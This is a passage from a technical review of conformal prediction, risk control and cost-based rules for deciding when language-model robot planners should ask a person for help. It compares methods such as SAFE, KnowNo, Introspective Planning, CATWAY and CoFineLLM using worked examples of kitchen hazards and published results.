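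Only experiments can therefore show how many failures a detector catches. Gu and colleagues trained and calibrated SAFE on some tasks and tested it on others. Changing tasks breaks exchangeability, so even the limit on false alarms is only approximate on the new tasks. The two versions of SAFE had AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78 on these tasks, averaged over four simulated combinations of policy and task set. The best alternative, which compared activations with those from earlier successes and failures, had 0.74. FAIL-Detect's two best methods had 0.71 and 0.66 after Gu and colleagues adapted them to many tasks.

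The average token probability had an AUROC of just 0.52 for OpenVLA on new tasks, and Zollo and Zemel also found it to be a weak signal before the first movement. So the activations contain information about failure that the policy's output probabilities do not. Still, an AUROC of 0.78 means that a failed run gets a lower failure score than a successful one more than a fifth of the time.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE under harder conditions, with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were justified with the share of failures caught, and averaged it over values of α from 0.1 to 0.9. Always raising an alarm scores well on F1 when failures are common, so it serves as a simple baseline.

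| Policy on a real robot | Always raise an alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

With π0, SAFE scored so far below the baseline that it probably missed most of the failures. SAFECAST adds runs with altered scenes and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. This helped with both policies, but with π0 the detector still scored below an alarm that always sounds. Rajaprakash and colleagues don't assume that the altered runs are exchangeable with ordinary ones, so they don't guarantee a limit on false alarms in a new setting.

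## Why covering the intended action does not make the robot safe

KnowNo's calibration uses one label per scenario, the action the user has in mind. Coverage therefore limits how often the prediction set omits that action, not how often the robot does something dangerous. A user can want something dangerous, and a robot can misread a user without causing harm.

### Three orders for the microwave

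In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) wrote 200 safety-critical scenarios of three types for a kitchen robot. In the first type, the instruction is ambiguous until the robot considers safety. "Place the bowl in the microwave" fits both a metal and a plastic bowl, but only the plastic one is safe. In the second, several options are safe. If the counter holds a stainless steel, a plastic and a ceramic bowl, the robot still has to ask whether the user wants plastic or ceramic. In the third, the instruction is clear but dangerous, such as "place a metal bowl in the microwave".

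The table shows what a robot does with some possible prediction sets when the calibration labels record only what the user wants.

| Bowls on the counter | Bowl the user wants | Bowls in the set | What the robot does | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal, plastic | Plastic | Plastic | Heats the plastic bowl | Covered |
| Metal, plastic | Plastic | Metal, plastic | Asks, with a dangerous option on the list | Covered |
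| Metal, plastic | Plastic | Metal | Heats the metal bowl | Miss |
| Steel, plastic, ceramic | Ceramic | Plastic | Heats the plastic bowl | Miss |
| Metal | Metal | Metal | Heats the metal bowl | Covered |

A harmless mix-up between the plastic and ceramic bowls counts as a miss, and an action that starts a fire counts as a success if the user asked for that action. A better planner doesn't help with the last row, where the user wants the metal bowl. The more reliably the model predicts what the user wants, the more confidently it picks the metal bowl, and the less often the robot asks.

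The engineer can extend coverage to refusals by including "refuse" among the candidate options and having the labeller mark it as correct for dangerous orders. If the prediction set then contains both "refuse" and "put metal bowl in microwave", the robot asks. This works only if the labeller recognises the hazard and the planner gives "refuse" enough confidence to pass the cutoff.

### Mistakes that nobody can stop

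Coverage does not distinguish between the two kinds of miss. If the set contains several options and all of them are wrong, the robot shows them to a person, who can halt it. If the set contains only one option and it is wrong, the robot carries it out without asking.

Suppose the robot asks in a share h of all scenarios and acts alone in the rest. The set misses the right option in at most a share ε of scenarios. In the worst case, every one of these misses is a single wrong option, which gives

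unassisted error rate ≤ ε ÷ (1 − h)

With ε = 0.15 and h = 0.60, the robot acts alone in 40 of 100 scenarios and may get as many as 15 of them wrong, so the limit on its unassisted error rate is 0.15 ÷ 0.40, or 37.5%. The guarantee also allows an unassisted error rate of zero, which would occur if all the misses fell in sets with several options.

The upper limit on how often the robot is wrong when it acts alone rises as it asks for help more. At a help rate of 20% the limit is about 19%, and at 85% it is 100%, because all the remaining solo actions could be wrong. In the KnowNo kitchen trials, the plan was wrong in 13% of scenarios and the robot asked in 67%, so up to 39% of its solo choices could have been wrong. The true rate was probably lower, since a robot acts alone when its model strongly prefers one option, and strong preferences are usually right more often than weak ones. But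 a model can be confident and wrong about things it has never learned, such as which bowls are made of metal.

### Introspective Planning

Liang and colleagues tried to improve the scores themselves, by giving the planner worked examples of reasoning about ambiguity and safety. Their system first builds a knowledge base:

1. A language model proposes options for each of 400 training tasks.
2. A person marks the valid ones.
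3. The model, which now sees the right answers, writes an explanation of why those options are valid.
4. The program stores the explanation under a vector that represents the meaning of the instruction.

When the robot receives a new instruction, the program retrieves the three entries with the most similar instructions and adds them to the prompt. The model lists its options, explains which are safe and fit the request, and then chooses. In the direct version, the model names the valid options. In the conformal version, the program scores the option letters after the explanation and applies a conformal cutoff, as in KnowNo.

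Liang and colleagues also objected to judging such systems only by success and help rates. If a user asks for a soda and the robot offers a Coke, a Sprite and an apple, the set contains the right drink and the robot asks, but it asks a silly question. They therefore added several measures:

- The over-ask rate is the share of unambiguous tasks in which the robot is uncertain.
- The overstep rate is the share of the robot's confident choices that are wrong.
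- The unsafe contamination rate is the share of prediction sets that include an unsafe option.
- The unsafe rate is the share of scenarios in which the robot is certain about an unsafe action, and so would carry it out without asking.

The overstep rate is slightly broader than the unassisted error rate because it also counts overconfident choices. On one benchmark, a baseline missed the user's intent in 3% of scenarios but overstepped in about 5%, so some of its oversteps must have been correct guesses in ambiguous tasks.

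The main test used 200 scenarios that mixed ordinary and safety-related tasks. GPT-4 Turbo was the planner, and the two conformal methods had a target of 85%. "Success" here means the set contains the intended action.

| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Help rate | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Over-ask rate | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
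| Overstep rate | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Unsafe contamination rate | 7.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Unsafe rate | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Over-asking fell a lot, but the lower overstep rate doesn't mean the robot took fewer wrong actions, because the two conformal systems acted alone in different numbers of scenarios. KnowNo acted alone in at most 22.5% of scenarios and was wrong in 35.3% of those, or at most about 8% of all scenarios. The introspective version acted alone in 37% and was wrong in 21.6% of those, which is also about 8% of the total. It took more correct actions on its own, which saves the user many questions but doesn't make the robot safer. The unsafe rates of 1.0% and 1.5% don't show a safety gain either, since they represent two and three scenarios out of 200.

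The direct version has no guarantee, but it beat the conformal version on every measure except the help rate. The model's list of valid options probably contained information that the program lost when it reduced the answer to letter scores and a single cutoff. Liang and colleagues regard this gap as a limitation of their work. They also tried calibrating on the complete set of valid options instead of the option the user meant, but the resulting prediction sets were too large to be useful.

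On the 200 safety-critical scenarios, KnowNo's prediction sets contained the intended action 83% of the time, close to the target. But 64% of the sets also contained an unsafe option, so avoiding the hazard often depended on the person who answered. The direct introspective version included the intended action 93% of the time and an unsafe option 6% of the time. Liang and colleagues report no result for their conformal version on these scenarios.

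GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and a current model would probably do better with either method, but covering an intention would still be different from avoiding a hazard. In their review, Lin and colleagues credit Introspective Planning with separating ambiguity from difficulty as causes of doubt. But Liang and colleagues warn that their own method can't tell different types of uncertainty apart and could therefore behave unsafely in safety-critical systems.

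### How an average hides a rare hazard

The coverage guarantee is marginal, so it promises little about a rare class of scenarios. If the class makes up a share π of the total, the guarantee implies only that

miss rate within the class ≤ ε ÷ π

For any class rarer than ε, this limit is above 100%, so it rules nothing out. If 2% of scenarios involve a serious hazard, the robot could get all of them wrong and still reach 98% coverage. To keep misses in that class below 5% using only the average coverage guarantee, an engineer would need ε = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, and the robot would ask about nearly everything.

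Misses tend to be concentrated in rare classes. A model has usually seen fewer examples of these classes, so it gives their correct answers lower scores, and a shared cutoff excludes those answers more often. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) cites earlier work in which a single threshold covered the majority class too often and the minority class too rarely. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) reports the same pattern in drug screening and finds that separate thresholds restored coverage of the minority class.

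### A threshold for each hazard

To set separate thresholds, the engineer sorts the calibration scenarios into classes and treats each class as its own calibration set. For a class k with n_k examples and an error level ε_k, the threshold q_k is the nonconformity score in position

⌈(n_k + 1)(1 − ε_k)⌉

among that class's scores. The guarantee then holds within the class:

P(right option is in the set | class k) ≥ 1 − ε_k

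The error levels can differ, for example 1% for anything that involves heat and 15% for drinks.

If the classes describe scenarios, the robot has to recognise the class from the scene and the instruction before it builds the set. The classes can also describe the right answer, as in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), in which case the program compares each candidate option with the threshold for that option's class.

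When answers are divided into classes, the engineer should give the strict level to "refuse". A strict level for "heat a metal object" would guarantee that the set contains this action nearly every time the user wants it, which would make the robot more obedient but no safer. Suppose the engineer has 39 orders that the robot should refuse and sets ε = 0.05 for them. The threshold is the 38th smallest score. If that score is 0.97, the set includes "refuse" whenever the model's confidence in it is at least 0.03. For the clear but dangerous order, the model might give 0.94 to heating the metal bowl and 0.04 to refusing. Both options are then in the set, so the robot asks. With a shared cutoff of 0.21, it would have heated the bowl. However, "refuse" will also pass its low cutoff in some harmless scenarios, where the robot will ask unnecessarily.

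The minimum calibration set size now applies to each class separately, as *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) points out. For ε = 0.01, each hazard needs at least 99 examples. If a hazard comes up once in 1,000 scenarios, the engineer would have to collect about 99,000 ordinary scenarios to find that many. The engineer can instead stage the hazard in simulation or in writing, and the guarantee for the class still holds as long as the staged cases resemble the real ones.

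When even staged examples are scarce, the engineer can pool classes with similar score distributions and give them one threshold. The guarantee then applies to the average over the pool, so coverage for one hazard can again fall below the target while the average meets it. For a hazard with no examples at all, *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) estimates a threshold from descriptions of the class, but states that no procedure can bound the coverage of a single class without calibration examples. In its experiments, the gain from the estimated thresholds disappeared once the researchers altered the descriptions by as much as descriptions of truly rare plant species differ from those of common ones.

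### Weighting mistakes by severity

Class thresholds still limit how often the set omits the right option, and an omission may be harmless. Conformal risk control replaces the omission with any loss the engineer chooses, within limits. Let s be a risk score that is higher when the action looks more doubtful, and let the robot act alone when s is at most τ. The engineer also gives each calibration scenario a severity w between 0 and 1 for the harm the robot's chosen action would cause. The loss in scenario i is

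L_i(τ) = w_i if s_i ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

and the threshold is the largest τ for which

(L_1(τ) + … + L_n(τ) + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

If the calibration and new scenarios are exchangeable, the expected loss in a new scenario is at most α. The added 1 accounts for the largest possible loss in that scenario. The guarantee also requires that the loss never rise as the robot becomes more cautious. KnowNo's cutoff does not meet this condition. As the cutoff falls, a set can grow from empty to one wrong option to two options, so the robot first asks, then acts wrongly, then asks again. Using a separate risk score avoids this problem.

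*CORA* (2026) applies this method to software that operates a phone, assigning a severity of 1 to harmful actions and 0 to all others. It describes α = 0.01 as a guarantee that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. The formula gives a weaker guarantee, because the average includes actions the software did not carry out. If the software acts alone in 20% of cases, up to 5% of its autonomous actions may be harmful.

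Severity weights also create a problem, because a bound on the weighted loss does not separately limit serious accidents. Suppose a fire has a severity of 1, a broken cup 0.1 and the wrong drink 0.01. With 999 calibration scenarios and α = 0.01, the losses can total at most 9. That allows nine fires, 90 broken cups or 900 wrong drinks. An engineer who wants few fires should set a separate limit for them. A limit of one fire in 10,000 scenarios requires at least 9,999 calibration scenarios, even if the robot starts no fire in any of them.

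### Errors among the actions taken alone

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses risk control to decide whether a robot should trust a language model's translation of an instruction into a logical formula. A planner then carries out the formula if it is accepted. The program accepts or withholds the formula based on a risk score computed from two checks. In one, a model translates the formula back into English and another model compares the result with the instruction. In the other, the translator repeats the translation five times and the program measures how much the formulas differ.

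The researchers compared a threshold from risk control with one from ordinary coverage calibration, using the same scores and data. GPT-5.2 translated the instructions into formulas, and the program was meant to accept a wrong formula for at most 10% of instructions. The table shows the percentage of all instructions for which the program accepted a wrong formula, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

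| Difficulty | Accept everything | Coverage threshold | Risk-controlled threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 42.3% | 32.6% | 6.9% |
| Medium | 43.4% | 32.9% | 9.7% |
| High | 55.1% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

Coverage calibration missed the limit by a wide margin because it sets the threshold so that most right answers pass, regardless of how many wrong answers also pass.

When Wang and colleagues calibrated on all three levels together, the program accepted only 34.7% of the formulas. The 10% error limit applies to all instructions, including those the program withheld. If errors reached that limit, 29% of the accepted formulas (0.10 ÷ 0.347) would be wrong. This is better than the translator's overall error rate of 48%, but a user who hears "10% risk" might expect only 10% of the accepted formulas to be wrong.

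Coarse scores can make low limits unattainable. If many calibration examples share the lowest risk score, the program has to accept all of them or none. If L₀ of them are errors, the limit can't be lower than (L₀ + 1) ÷ (n + 1). Disagreement between five translations has only a few possible values, and many wrong formulas came out the same all five times. With that score alone, the lowest possible limit was 27%, compared with 4.8% for the two checks combined.

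To limit the unassisted error rate itself, an engineer can fix the rule for acting alone and then test it on fresh scenarios. If the robot acts alone m times and is right every time, the engineer can be 95% confident that the unassisted error rate is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/m)

This takes 59 correct actions for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%. A robot that acts alone in 40% of scenarios would need about 150 labelled scenarios for the 5% limit and 750 for the 1% limit, and more if it makes any mistakes. The scenarios must be independent, and an engineer who tries several thresholds on the same data must correct for choosing the best one. Wang and colleagues also point to work that builds such conditional guarantees into the calibration, which requires a modified form of exchangeability.

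### Learning from people who press stop

All these methods need someone to judge in advance which actions are right or how much harm they would do. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires less from people. A person watches the robot, possibly in simulation, and stops any run that becomes unsafe. The program records the robot's state at that moment.

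From N such error states, the program measures how far each one is from its nearest neighbour among the others. It sorts these distances and takes the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as a radius. In later runs, the robot raises an alert whenever it comes within this radius of a recorded error state. If the new run and the recorded ones come from the same distribution, then

P(no alert | the run becomes unsafe) ≤ ε

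SAFE, the failure detector in the previous section, limits false alarms but not missed failures. This method limits missed failures instead, so false alarms can vary. Feldman and colleagues reduce the false alarms by also measuring the distance to states from safe runs.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated quadcopter whose controller had no information about four obstacles in the room. The quadcopter crashed in 52% of the demonstration flights. With 25 recorded crashes and ε = 0.2, none of 50 test flights ended in a collision. The guarantee allowed collisions without an alert in up to 0.2 × 0.52, or about 10%, of flights. The researchers also repeated the procedure 20 times with 500 test flights each, and the share of flights that crashed without an alert stayed within the limit.

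In the proof, an alert counts as successful even if it comes at the moment of the crash, so the people who label the runs should press stop early. The method also depends on a sensible measure of distance. In a kitchen, a run that ends with a metal bowl in the microwave may look much like one with a plastic bowl. The guarantee would still hold, but the robot would raise an alert nearly every time it approached the microwave.

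For a limit of 1%, most of the guarantees need at least 99 examples, and a limit on the unassisted error rate needs about three times as many. Some examples are also much harder to find than others.

| What stays below 1% | What a person has to label | Fewest examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the set omits the intended action | The intended action | 99 scenarios |
| The same, within one hazard class | The right action, including refusals | 99 scenarios of that class |
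| Average severity of harm from acting alone | The harm the chosen action would do | 99 scenarios |
| Wrong actions among those taken alone | Whether each action was right | 299 solo actions, all of them right |
| Unsafe runs without an alert | The moment the run became unsafe | 99 unsafe runs |

### Tests with kitchen hazards

Tests of conformal asking on physical hazards seem rare. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) provide one in *AmbiK*, a text dataset of 1,000 pairs of ambiguous and clear kitchen instructions. In 15.5% of the pairs, safety resolves the ambiguity, as when the robot has to pick a microwave-safe plate for chicken wings. They calibrated KnowNo on 100 examples with a target of 80%.

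| Model | Coverage, safety tasks | Help rate, safety tasks | Help rate, clear tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 26% | 56% | 58% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 52% | 52% |

The coverage figures are hard to trust. Poor scores should lead to larger sets and more questions, so they can't explain coverage of 6% against a target of 80%. Ivanova and colleagues measured coverage by searching the options for keywords, and by this measure a robot that always follows the model's first choice scored zero with every model and task type. When they ran KnowNo on its own kitchen tasks, the results were more plausible, with a 79% success rate and an 85% help rate. The discrepancy probably comes from how the benchmark measures coverage on its longer tasks.

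The help rates are more informative. With each of the four models, the robot asked about hazardous instructions no more often than about clear ones. Ivanova and colleagues consider questions about hazardous instructions unnecessary, because common knowledge should settle them, but more forgivable than others. A robot that lacks this knowledge should still ask, yet with the two GPT models the robot never asked about a hazardous instruction. All four models are old, so current ones may be better at distinguishing hazardous instructions from clear ones.

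*CAPSafe* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks concentrate on openly dangerous orders, which a robot can refuse. Many hazards arise from the scene instead. "Heat the soup" is harmless unless the soup is in a metal bowl. The CAPSafe benchmark tests whether safe demonstrations, written guidelines or self-reflection help a model notice such hazards. At least four of the earlier benchmarks in its comparison, including SafeAgentBench and EARBench, don't grade hazards by severity, so an engineer would have to add grades before using them for severity-weighted risk control.

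## How often the robot asks, and how that rate can be lowered

A coverage guarantee is little use to a user who has to answer a question every minute. Researchers report the help rate in two ways. The step rate is the share of decisions in which the robot asks for help, and the task rate is the share of tasks in which it asks at least once.

### From steps to tasks

If the robot asks in a share h of its steps and the questions arise independently, the chance of at least one question in a task of T steps is

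1 − (1 − h)^T

| Step rate | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A robot that asks in one step out of ten interrupts 88% of its 20-step tasks. To interrupt fewer than 10% of them, it could ask in only about one step out of 190.

Questions may also cluster in a few tasks, so a published step rate can't be converted into a task rate without knowing how the questions are spread. With 20-step tasks and a step rate of 5%, the task rate is 5% if the robot asks at every step of a few hard tasks and never in the others, but 100% if it asks exactly once in each task.

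### What makes the robot ask more

The first factor is the error level. A stricter target lowers the cutoff, so the robot asks more often. In grid-world tests by Wang and colleagues, the same planner asked in 1.0% of steps with a target of 85%, 4.4% with 90%, 9.7% with 95% and 13.3% with 96%.

Poor scores also lead to more questions. The translator by Sundarsingh and colleagues scores answers by how often they recur across samples. With ten samples per step and a target of 95%, it asked the user in 3.4% of steps and 30% of tasks. With five samples, the scores were coarser, and it asked in 4.7% of steps and 58% of tasks. The extra questions did not raise the success rate, which stayed at about 95%.

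Some instructions really are ambiguous, and a better model cannot remove those questions. Suppose 40 out of 100 instructions have two equally likely readings, and an otherwise perfect robot guesses whenever it doesn't ask. Half of its guesses are wrong. With an error level of 15%, it can afford 15 mistakes, so it may guess in 30 of the ambiguous cases and has to ask in the other ten. For a share a of such instructions, the help rate can't fall below

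a − 2ε

which is 30% for ε = 0.05 and 38% for ε = 0.01. As the user demands fewer mistakes, the floor rises towards the full share of ambiguous instructions.

Real systems ask more often than they need to. In a household test by Derner, 87 of 441 instructions (20%) were ambiguous. His decision gate, CATWAY, asked for clarification on 29% of all instructions, averaged over six model configurations. The robot therefore asked about at least 9% of all instructions when it should have carried them out or refused them.

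### A low rate can hide wrong guesses

The help rate doesn't measure whether a robot asks about the right things. Three hypothetical robots each receive 100 instructions, 20 of which have two equally likely readings. All three carry out the clear instructions correctly.

| Robot | Questions about ambiguous instructions | Questions about clear instructions | Help rate | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
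| A | 20 | 8 | 28% | 0 |
| B | 4 | 24 | 28% | 8 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0% | 10 |

Robots A and B have the same help rate, but B asks unnecessary questions about clear instructions and guesses what most of the ambiguous ones mean. Robot C looks best if we compare only help rates.

When Derner directly prompted the models to choose between executing, asking and refusing, they asked for help with about 23% of the household instructions and carried out 92% of the clear ones. CATWAY asked for help with about 29% and carried out 72% of the clear ones. Yet direct prompting had three times CATWAY's average loss under the penalties Derner assigned to each kind of mistake. A help rate is therefore informative only alongside an error rate, and preferably the over-asking rate as well.

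### Weighing a mistake against a question

The coverage rule takes no account of how bad a mistake would be or how much a question bothers the user. The cost rule starts from both. Let p be the probability that the robot's preferred action is right. If the answer to a question would settle the matter, the robot should ask when

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of a question

It therefore acts alone only when

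p > 1 − (cost of a question ÷ cost of an error)

If heating the wrong bowl is 100 times as bad as asking a question, the robot acts alone only above 99% confidence. If bringing the wrong drink is twice as bad as asking, it acts alone above 50%. A robot that is 90% confident in both cases brings the drink and asks about the bowl. If both tasks shared one conformal cutoff, the robot would treat them alike.

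Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, apply the rule to a simulated arm that has failed at a task and has to diagnose the cause. They score outcomes in retries, where a correct repair counts as 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question counts as 3. If the person always knew the cause, the formula would give a threshold of 70% confidence, below which the robot should ask. They assume instead that the person is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. This makes a question less useful and lowers the threshold to 59%. With the same person, the threshold is 82% if a question counts as 1 retry and 24% if it counts as 6. If it counts as 10, the robot should never ask.

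A more general version computes the value of asking a question. In *Value of Information* (2026), a language-model agent compares the result it expects from acting now with the results it expects after each possible answer. The difference is the question's value, and the agent asks the most valuable question if that value exceeds the penalty for asking. Suppose a user wants fruit and will be happy with either the apple or the orange. The robot may be completely unsure which one to bring, but the question has no value because the answer can't improve the result.

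*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that compares its uncertainty about the user's goal with the cost of interrupting. Its uncertainty measure, entropy, doesn't distinguish an even choice between two fruits from an even choice between a metal and a plastic bowl. The interruption cost is the useful part of the design. It is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, so the robot spaces out its questions unless it is very unsure.

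### A price for every kind of mistake

Derner extends the cost rule to robots that can also refuse an instruction. CATWAY estimates how likely an instruction is to be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then picks the action with the lowest expected loss. He chose the following losses and calls them preferences, not estimates of real damage.

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
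|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing the first two rows gives the condition for acting without a question:

p(clear) > 5 × p(ambiguous) + 2 × p(infeasible) + 18 × p(unsafe)

Suppose the probability that an instruction is clear is 0.90. If the remaining probability is split into 0.06 for ambiguous, 0.02 for infeasible and 0.02 for unsafe, the right-hand side is 0.70 and the robot acts. If the split is 0.04, 0.02 and 0.04, the right-hand side is 0.96 and the robot asks. The robot is equally confident that the instruction is clear in both cases, but the instruction is more likely to be unsafe in the second. An operator who thinks 20 is too low a penalty for an unsafe action can raise it without refitting the probabilities. The robot will then ask more often but refuse no more often than before.

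The probabilities are hard to estimate. Derner's models are asked ten times which of the four conditions applies, and in the calibration data all ten answers agreed for 74 to 98% of the instructions, depending on the configuration. The program can't treat a unanimous vote as certain, so it has to leave some probability for the conditions that no answer named. With the losses above, the gate executes after ten votes for "clear" only if it gives that condition a probability of more than about 89.3%. In one configuration the fitted value works out at 89.7%, and the gate acted on such votes. In another it was 88.6%, about one percentage point lower, so the gate never carried out a clear instruction and the robot asked about nearly everything.

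CATWAY avoids this by having the model also rate the instruction's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A logistic regression, fitted on 432 labelled household instructions, combines these ratings with the vote. Each decision takes eleven calls to the model.

### The case for each rule

Supporters of the cost rule object that meeting a coverage target does not guarantee that serious accidents or pointless questions will be rare. The cost rule also lets operators debate openly whether a fire is 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a question, a judgement that choosing ε leaves implicit.

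The main objection to the cost rule is that it depends on the planner's probabilities being accurate. Suppose a planner reports 99.5% confidence in decisions that are right only 90% of the time, an error costs 100 and a question costs 1. The robot never asks, because it calculates an expected cost of only 0.5 for acting alone. Over 100 decisions it makes ten mistakes on average, at a cost of 1,000, while asking every time would have cost 100. Under the coverage rule, the robot responds to this overconfidence by asking more often, so it doesn't make more mistakes.

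High stakes make this worse. If an error is 100,000 times as bad as a question, the robot needs 99.999% confidence to act without asking, and no calibration set of a realistic size can show whether that figure is accurate. People also have to agree on how bad errors and questions are, because the confidence threshold depends directly on that judgment. A parent and a teenager, for example, may disagree widely about how bad an interruption is.

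Pathak and Krishna found that a language model can be a poor source of the missing confidence. They tested six open vision-language models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. On failed grasps, one model stated a confidence of 50 in every episode and another stated 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. They therefore replaced stated confidence with each model's measured accuracy on 25 labelled episodes for each type of failure. This makes p more trustworthy, but p is then the same for every episode of a type, so the robot asks about all of them or none.

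Telling the models the penalties did not help either. Pathak and Krishna raised the stated penalty for a question from 1 to 10. Three models kept asking in every episode. One model's rate fell from 97% to 77%, and another asked in only 19 to 29% of episodes, even when the penalty was low and it should always have asked. Larger models might do better, but with these six an engineer would have to compute the threshold outside the model. Derner found something similar with newer small models. Stating the losses in the prompt gave an average loss of 0.57 per household instruction, compared with 0.28 for CATWAY.

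Derner also compared CATWAY with a conformal rule that builds its sets from the four conditions. On the household instructions, the conformal rule's average loss was 0.40, but its difference from CATWAY's was statistically significant in only two of the six configurations. The rules were practically equal in two new robot domains. Because CATWAY is the rule that minimises average loss, even the household result is weak evidence of which rule users would prefer. Neither rule executed any of the 142 unsafe instructions in these tests, which used only text, without a moving robot.

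The choice probably depends on whether the engineer has reliable probabilities. The cost rule makes better use of them, especially when some mistakes are much worse than others. Without them, the coverage rule at least limits how often the right option is missing. The severity-weighted risk control described in the previous section lies between the two because it accounts for harm without needing calibrated scores, but it doesn't account for the burden of asking a question.

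### Training the planner to leave one option

Conformal prediction normally starts after the planner's training is over. *CoFineLLM* trains the planner with the prediction sets in mind. Wang and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss:

L = L_CE + λ × L_CP

The first term, cross-entropy, is the average of −log(p_right), where p_right is the model's confidence in the right action. It falls as that confidence rises. The second term is the average of

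ψ × max(p_rival − δ, 0)

where δ is the conformal cutoff, p_rival is the highest confidence among the wrong actions, and ψ is 1 if the right action passes the cutoff and 0 if it doesn't. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts.

In the two-bowl example, with a cutoff of 0.21, the model gives 0.44 to the plastic bowl, which is correct, and 0.41 to the metal one. Both are above the cutoff, so the penalty is the metal bowl's excess, 0.41 − 0.21 = 0.20. Training lowers the model's confidence in the metal bowl, and once it is below 0.21, the penalty is zero and the robot can act without asking. The penalty depends only on the wrong option with the highest confidence, which fits the goal of reducing questions, since even one wrong option left alongside the right one makes the robot ask.

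If the plastic bowl had a confidence of 0.15, it would fall below the cutoff and the penalty would be zero, so only cross-entropy would affect training. The planner therefore learns to include the right action in the set before it learns to remove the others.

The cutoff depends on the model, which changes during training. The program therefore recomputes δ from a calibration set at regular intervals and treats it as a constant in between. It never differentiates the cutoff itself. The obstacle to gradient-based training is ψ, which jumps from 0 to 1, and Wang and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth curve:

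ψ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(p_right − δ)))

A larger k makes the curve steeper. As a side effect of the smoothing, the penalty now also shrinks when the right action's confidence falls towards the cutoff. Cross-entropy pushes that confidence up, so λ has to be small enough for cross-entropy to outweigh the penalty. That may be why the smallest of the three λ values tested, 0.1, gave the lowest step rate, at 9.7%. The rate was 10.1% for 0.3 and 11.5% for 0.5.

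### Fewer questions on a grid

The researchers tested *CoFineLLM* in BabyAI-Text, a simulated 6 × 6 grid with coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors. A typical instruction is "put the yellow ball next to the red key", and the robot chooses among six actions, such as turning left or picking something up. The planner was Gemma3-1B, a small Google model. The researchers used 4,000 tasks for training, 400 for calibration and 400 for testing, and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows results for a target of 95%.

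| Planner | Average set size | Steps with a question | Tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.000 | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned with an earlier conformal loss | 6.000 | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned with cross-entropy only | 1.138 | 12.7% | 58.8% |
| *CoFineLLM* | 1.109 | 9.7% | 50.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning brought by far the largest improvement. The new penalty then removed about a quarter of the remaining questions, but half of the tasks still had at least one. The planner learned nothing from the earlier conformal loss, which was designed for image classifiers. The untrained model was confidently wrong, with scores close to 0 or 1, where the smoothed loss is too flat to provide a useful gradient. *CoFineLLM* avoids this problem because its cross-entropy loss still corrects confident mistakes.

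The researchers also changed the target after training without training the planner again.

| Target | Cross-entropy only: steps / tasks with a question | *CoFineLLM*: steps / tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% / 23.7% | 1.0% / 7.8% |
| 90% | 7.2% / 40.0% | 4.4% / 29.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% / 62.2% | 13.3% / 61.7% |

The advantage is large at 85% and nearly gone at 96%, where users who care most about mistakes would want it.

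With a target of 85%, *CoFineLLM* produced a correct plan in 97% of tasks. This is surprising, because coverage should be close to the target when calibration and test tasks are exchangeable. One possible explanation is that a grid can have several routes to the same object. If the planner picks a different but equally good route, calibration may count that as a miss and lower the cutoff, and the robot then asks more often than it needs to. A user who wanted 95% correct plans would have done better here with a target of 85% than 95%, because the robot would still have met that goal while asking in 8% of tasks instead of 50%. But the user could only have learned this from a test, because the guarantee is only for 85%.

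Most of these questions probably have little to do with ambiguity, since the instructions name objects by type and colour. A user who has asked for the yellow ball doesn't want to decide whether the robot should turn left or go forward. In this setting a lower help rate is better, as long as the plans stay correct.

### Instructions as logical formulas

*ConformalNL2LTL* lowers the rate by consulting a second model before a person. Sundarsingh and colleagues use it to translate instructions into linear temporal logic, or LTL, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Its building blocks are propositions that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is in storage". Besides "and" (∧) and "not" (¬), the language has operators for time:

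- □ means "always", so □¬crate_8 means that the robot never picks up crate 8.
- ◇ means "eventually".
- U means "until", so ¬region_5 U street_4 means that the robot stays out of region 5 until it reaches street 4.

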